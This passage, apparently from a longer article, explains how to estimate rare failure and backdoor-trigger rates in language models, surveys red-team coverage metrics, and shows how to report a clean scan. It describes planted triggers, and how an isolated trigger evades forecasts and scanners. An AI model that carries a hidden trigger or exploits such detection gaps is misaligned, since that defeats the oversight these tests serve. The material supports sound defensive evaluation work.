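Other researchers have tried to estimate how often a model fails when failures are too rare to appear in a sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a given token was the model's top prediction on random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

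Two of the methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the behaviour is more common, and gives each hit a smaller weight to compensate. For example, suppose a phrase has a 10^−15 chance of appearing at a given position and the new distribution raises this to one in 1,000. Each hit then gets a weight of 10^−12, so the average is still 10^−15. However, to construct such a distribution, the tester must find out which tokens matter. Wu and Hilton's methods do this with gradients, so, like trigger inversion, they work only if partly correct triggers have some effect. Wu and Hilton describe estimating the probability of a behaviour as at least as hard as finding an input that produces it.

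The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values, called activations. The better of the two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but QLD doesn't need an input that produces the behaviour. Wu and Hilton compare estimating a probability without such an input to a calculation about SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that a random input gives it with probability 2^−256. That estimate relies on knowing how the function behaves, and a tester rarely knows this about a suspect model.

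Parulekar and Liu used the same models and inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the activations in each of nine rounds, the estimated rate is one in a billion. The method was less biased than QLD, but it draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, and a poor fit sometimes made its estimates far too low. A planted trigger could easily cause a poor fit, because it may produce activations unlike any in the sample.

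*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper on simple feed-forward networks, estimates a network's expected output by calculation instead of sampling. So far this works for wide networks with random weights, which are untrained and therefore have no learned backdoor.

A model's answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate these rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, drawing answers from a version of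 the model that they had steered towards harmful ones.

The exact wording mattered too. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but a paraphrase raised it to 19%. A tester who runs each prompt once, in one wording, could easily miss such failures.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model's near misses in testing can indicate how often it will fail when it receives more queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, including queries that never produced one in the test. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, plotted on a suitable scale, and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

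Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 10^−8 chance of producing the output, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10^−6 chance. The second exponent is three quarters of the first, and on the scale that Jones and colleagues use, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters again. The forecast is 10^−4.5 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 10^−3.4, or about one in 2,400, for the most dangerous in 100,000.

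Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries.

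In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that forecasts based on a test set can be too low when the set lacks a rare kind of prompt. They told a model to keep a password secret and tried to extract it with various prompts, 0.32% of which an optimiser had strengthened. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of the strengthened ones, while a set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one, so the forecasts were usually too low. The same happened with toxic prompts from real users, where forecasts of the highest chance of an offensive reply were too low for all eleven models tested.

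Fine-tuning the password model to make its failures easier to forecast reduced the squared error about 60-fold. But the training data included the rare prompts, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

Any such forecast fails if the trigger is isolated. In the earlier example of model C, the probability of the attacker's target stays at 0.2% until all three trigger tokens are present. On every prompt without the complete trigger, model C can give exactly the same probabilities as a clean model, so any forecast based on those prompts is the same for both models. Extrapolation works only if a backdoor also affects inputs near the trigger, as many planted backdoors do.

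### What red teams mean by coverage

Red teams try to make a model misbehave before its users do. People on a red team usually read each answer before choosing the next prompt. Automated red teams often use another language model to write the prompts. Jones and colleagues, for instance, used a version of Claude to generate 100,000 queries designed to elicit a particular recipe. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) uses personas to vary a set of seed prompts. These methods would produce "Quartz ledger:" only by chance, because they are designed to find prompts whose meaning might lead to harm.

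Red teams often report coverage, but not in the sense used for covering arrays. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an exercise reaches. *AutoPI* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read, divides attacks into techniques and defines coverage as the share of techniques that succeed at least once. By this definition, an exercise in which every attack fails has zero coverage, however many prompts the red team tried. The measure is useful for comparing attackers, but it can't show how much a clean exercise has ruled out.

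Coverage also depends on effort. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), the system kept finding new combinations of risk and strategy as it generated more prompts, so there was no sign that the search was complete. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a trade-off in which, for a fixed amount of compute, prompts that raise coverage or diversity may be less like what real users write.

Developers' published safety reports rarely give enough detail to calculate even the 3/m bound. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur also looked at the evaluation programmes of METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. These programmes focus more on whether results carry over to new kinds of attack than on whether the samples are large enough or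 resemble real use.

### Counting a whole scan as one trial

Kaur counts a whole red-team campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, because the prompts are not independent when each is based on the last answer. The campaign's value as evidence depends on q₁, the chance that it finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1−q₁)/(1−q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the odds fall by a factor of nine. If q₁ stays at 90% but q₀ is 85%, they fall by only a third.

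The same formula applies to scanners that neither enumerate triggers nor sample random prompts. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with a fixed-answer backdoor. If we take its false-alarm rate as zero, a clean result multiplies the odds of such a backdoor by 5/41, or about 0.12. A tester who put the chance of one at 10% before the scan should lower it to about 1.3%. For a kind of backdoor that the scanner finds only 10% of the time, a clean result would lower the same 10% chance only to about 9%.

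To estimate q₁, a tester needs models known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

### How to state a clean result

The table describes a hypothetical scan for two-token phrases that make a model switch languages. It includes enough detail for a reader to judge the scan.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | the model answers an English question in another language |
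| Trigger class | a fixed phrase at the start of the user's message |
| Trigger length | exactly two tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^10 phrases) |
| Source inputs | questions drawn at random from 10,000 logged customer questions |
| Success threshold | the phrase works on at least 90% of these questions |
| Access | outputs only, with one answer per prompt and no random sampling |
| Queries | two per phrase, plus 200 for each phrase that worked at least once |
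| Result | no phrase worked on 160 or more of its 200 extra questions |
| Confidence | at least a 98.9% chance of detecting any given trigger in this class |

The confidence figure allows for the 1% chance that a 90% trigger fails on both of the first two questions, and for the tiny chance that it works on fewer than 160 of the next 200. It is the chance that the scan would detect a trigger if there were one, not the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan.

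The tester can check the procedure by planting 50 different two-token triggers in copies of the model and running the same test on each planted phrase. If the test detects all 50, the rule of three puts its miss rate for triggers planted this way below 6%.

The tester needs to state any claim about ordinary use separately. For example, the tester could report that 100,000 independent prompts from last month's traffic, with one answer each, produced no unexpected change of language. The failure rate on such traffic is then below three in 100,000, at 95% confidence.
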